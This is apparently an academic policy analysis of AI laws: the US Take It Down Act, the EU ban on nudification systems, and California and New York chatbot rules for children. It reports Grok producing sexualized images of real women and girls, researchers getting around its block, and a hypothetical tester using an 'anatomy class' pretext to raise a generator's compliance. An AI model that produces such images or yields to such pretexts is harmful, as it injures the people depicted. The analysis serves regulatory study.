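Gormley (1983) tested a related idea in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, three years before publishing the four kinds of regulatory politics. Gormley asked when two kinds of advocate succeed at the state commissions that regulate energy and telephone companies. Grass-roots advocates are citizen groups. Proxy advocates are state officials, such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel, who speak for consumers.

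Gormley sorted issues by technical complexity and by consumer conflict, or how much consumers disagree. For example, a discount for poor households may raise everyone else's bills. Gormley expected citizen groups to be effective on technically simple issues, and proxy advocates to be effective where consumers agreed. A statistical analysis of 51 commissions across four issue areas confirmed both expectations, as did case studies based on interviews with 284 advocates, utility executives and regulators in 12 states.

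Disagreement among consumers therefore limited the professional advocates more than complexity did, probably because an attorney general can hire accountants and engineers but cannot argue for consumers who want opposite things. Later evidence also suggests that such advocates can influence a technical decision. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) found that states with consumer advocates allowed electric utilities returns 0.45 percentage points lower than states without them, which cut the average utility's operating income by 3.7%.

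Gormley studied who succeeds before an agency, not who writes a statute, and did not test the effect of public attention. Applied to AI, the study suggests that parents and victims can win simple rules on their own but will need paid experts on their side for harder ones, and that those experts will struggle if the public is divided.

### Fake nudes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, students at high schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Some of the girls and their parents campaigned for a federal law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the act's supporters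 included technology industry leaders.

The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A fake counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, and a jury can decide that without an engineer's help. Online platforms must remove an image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

Congress left enforcement of the removal duty, and some minor details, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law firm Wiley notes in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that the FTC's chairman sent platforms guidance that went beyond the text of the statute, for example by saying they should give each request an identifying number. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) presents such numbers as one of many ways to let people track a request. Settling details like these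 involves much less discretion than choosing which score on a toxin test counts as dangerous.

The act is simple partly because Congress placed duties on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but not on the company that built the image generator. Congress therefore did not have to decide what makes a generator safe, and AI developers had little reason to fight the bill. Some technology companies supported the act, so it is weak evidence for Culpepper's claim that business loses when salience rises.

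### Grok and the EU ban

The European Union chose to regulate the AI system as well. In late December 2025, xAI gave its Grok chatbot an image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to undress real women and girls in photos. Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok generated three million sexualized images in less than two weeks.

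xAI restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked it for everyone in places where such images are illegal, though researchers found ways around the block. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok. In March 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing such pictures, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports.

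"Nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, had been popular since 2017, according to Euronews (2026). Legislators could have banned them in the AI Act of 2024, when the subject was no harder to understand, but they did not act without the attention that the Grok scandal later brought.

In March 2026, Parliament and the Council both added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to ease the burden on companies. The Commission's version contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some members of Parliament had doubted that an explicit ban was necessary, but four governments, including those of France and Germany, threatened to block the whole package without it. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, and the ban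 began to apply on December 2.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is very specific about which sexual deepfakes it covers. It lists the body parts, excludes cartoons and allows medical uses. It bans outright any system intended to produce such images without consent. General image generators are harder to regulate because almost any capable one could produce these images. The law bans a general generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

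Suppose a tester asks an image generator 1,000 times to undress the person in a photograph, and it complies five times. Someone has to decide whether 0.5% is low enough. If the tester then pretends to be teaching an anatomy class and the generator complies 200 times, someone also has to decide whether that trick was foreseeable. A toxin test requires the same kinds of decision, about where to set the cut-off and how hard testers should try to get harmful output, and developers' engineers know most about both.

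The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines when the ban took effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible the day the ban began, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act.

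### What the same amendment postponed

The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Parliament approved the ban and the delay in a single vote, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The same legislators rushed through one AI rule and postponed another, so a change in party control cannot explain the difference. Complexity can explain it, because a ban on nudification apps does not need a finished technical standard before it starts. But attention also differed, as no scandal comparable to Grok had put hiring software on front pages that winter.

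Legislators did take one decision away from the Commission, which had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text set fixed dates instead. Legislators could choose the dates without help, but they still depended on the standards committees for the content of the standards.

### Chatbots for children

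In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. She told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that hers was the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company in the United States (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

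Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025, almost a year after Garcia sued. The law covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users at risk to crisis services. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

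Legislators chose the three-hour interval, but companies write the protocols, much as they write their own safety frameworks under SB 53. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could amount to a total ban on children using these products.

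Companies changed some products before any law required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 later that fall, which SB 243 did not require. The lawsuits and the threat of stricter laws are more likely to have caused these changes than the text of SB 243.

Other states followed quickly. Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, count 464 state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 requires developers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual conversations with minors, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*.

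California and New York then went further in different ways. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed in October, lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companion chatbots may not use with children, such as flattery or encouraging secrecy (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). Both legislatures faced the same harm and the same technology, so complexity does not explain why New York banned specific behavior and California relied on companies' assessments.

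Congress moved more slowly. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025 by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by August.

### The laws side by side

California's SB 53, on frontier models, serves as the comparison.

| | Take It Down Act | EU nudification ban | California SB 243 | California SB 53 |
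|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Fake nudes at US high schools, October 2023 | Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 |
| Months to law | 19 | 7 | 12 | 34 |
| Most specific part | Removal within 48 hours | List of prohibited images | Reminders every three hours | 15 days to report an incident |
| Left to others | Details of the removal process | Which safeguards are adequate | Self-harm protocols | Tests, danger levels and safeguards |
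| What companies changed | Platforms had to set up removal systems | xAI restricted Grok before the ban | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, beyond what the law required | Large developers had to publish frameworks, which several already had |

Laws on the simpler subjects passed faster, but how much faster depends on where the count starts. Garcia's son died in February 2024, 20 months before SB 243, and nudification apps had existed for about nine years when the EU banned them. ChatGPT's release is an even less precise starting point for SB 53, because it didn't cause the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. The EU ban also benefited from being part of the Omnibus, a package already under way that legislators had to finish before the high-risk duties took effect in August. Supporters of the ban could exploit that deadline.

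Legislators wrote in full the rules that needed the least technical judgment, those on removing a picture or showing a reminder. But wherever a law covers the AI model's own behavior, it uses words such as "adequate" or leaves the company to write a plan, even when the subject is a fake nude.

### Hard questions in a simple subject

The chatbot laws are a mixed case because some of their central tasks are technically hard, such as determining which users are minors. Under the GUARD Act, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, companies would have to check a government ID or use another "commercially reasonable" method, a phrase that leaves much of the choice to them. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. Adults would also have to prove their age, so the rule divides the public between parents who want strict checks and people who don't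 want to hand over an ID, an example of what Gormley calls consumer conflict.

Detecting a user at risk is harder still. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them are in danger. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 teenagers correctly and 9,990 by mistake. If the law required a message to parents each time, more than nine in ten messages would be false alarms. A stricter setting that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% would produce 999 false alarms but miss 400 teenagers in danger. SB 243 does not specify which setting to use.

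According to Nhando, the Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or told his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If the family is right, the detector worked and the company failed in deciding how to respond to its warnings. A legislature could regulate that response without knowing how the detector works, for example by requiring a human to review repeated warnings.

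Even deciding which products a law should cover can be difficult. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026) argues that companion apps need different rules from general assistants, which teenagers use mostly for schoolwork and information, and that the GUARD Act fails to distinguish the two. An assistant that remembers a student's name and responds warmly could fall under a ban meant for AI girlfriends.

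### Victims and party agreement

Simple subjects also tend to have victims whom voters can recognize. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam Raine's mother holding his photograph at an event for the state's new child safety laws. By contrast, frontier AI laws are mainly about disasters that have not happened, and job applicants rejected by biased software may never find out. The deepfake and chatbot laws could therefore have passed quickly as much because of the victims as because the rules were simple.

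Party agreement is another possible cause. The Take It Down Act had almost no opponents, and politicians of both parties sponsored Colorado's chatbot law. But the GUARD Act stalled despite visible victims and unanimous committee support, so these advantages do not guarantee speed. Party agreement also helped Illinois's frontier law pass the House quickly, but that law left the choice of tests to developers. Visible victims and party agreement may therefore better explain when a law passes than who supplies its details.

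### Who decides that a subject is complicated

Cizmar's argument that political debate makes issues easy fits the fight over chatbots. Hawley calls the GUARD Act's requirements "pretty basic things" and the dispute one between people and profit. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards. Both could be sincere, but Hawley's description makes legislators seem competent to write the rule, while Ambrose's makes a larger role for industry seem sensible.

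Advocates can simplify a rule by changing who has to comply, as Congress did when it regulated the publication of deepfakes instead of the tools that generate them. They can also make a difficult rule sound simple. New York's law bans flattery, but a policy analyst quoted by ABC News points out that several of its categories are vague or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. Companies can exaggerate the difficulty by raising technical objections to a rule that would work well enough.

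Framing an issue simply doesn't always make a rule easy to check. A ban on releasing any model that helps a poisoner could be as short as the ban on nudification apps, and SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models came close to being such a rule. But while an official can type a request into an image generator and see whether a fake nude appears, finding out whether a model's instructions for a toxin would work takes a specialist and a secure laboratory.

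### Cases that could separate the explanations

The best further cases would break up the combination of a simple rule, visible victims and party agreement.

| Case | What makes it useful | Result that would favor simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to notify the government before training a very large model | Simple rule, no visible victims | Legislators pass it quickly and write the details |
| Safety rules after a fatal self-driving car crash | Visible victims, technically hard rule | Legislators act but leave the performance tests to others |
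| Bans on fake videos of political candidates | Simple rule, visible victims, possible party conflict | Legislators write detailed bans even where the parties disagree |

If the notification bill stalled but the crash led to a detailed statute, visible victims would seem to matter more than simplicity. If bans on fake candidate videos passed only where the parties agreed, party politics would be the better explanation.

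Framing can change how hard a rule seems while the technology stays the same, so it needs a different test. Researchers could give legislators the same chatbot bill with two descriptions, one about a dangerous product and one about the accuracy of detectors, and ask which parts they would leave to an agency or to companies. The EU's nudification guidelines will provide a real-world test after comments close on January 8, 2027. If the final guidelines define "adequate" safeguards as whatever filters the large developers already use, developers' technical staff will have decided what even this rule requires. The regulator will have decided it if the guidelines instead set a failure rate that independent testers chose and some developers cannot yet meet.
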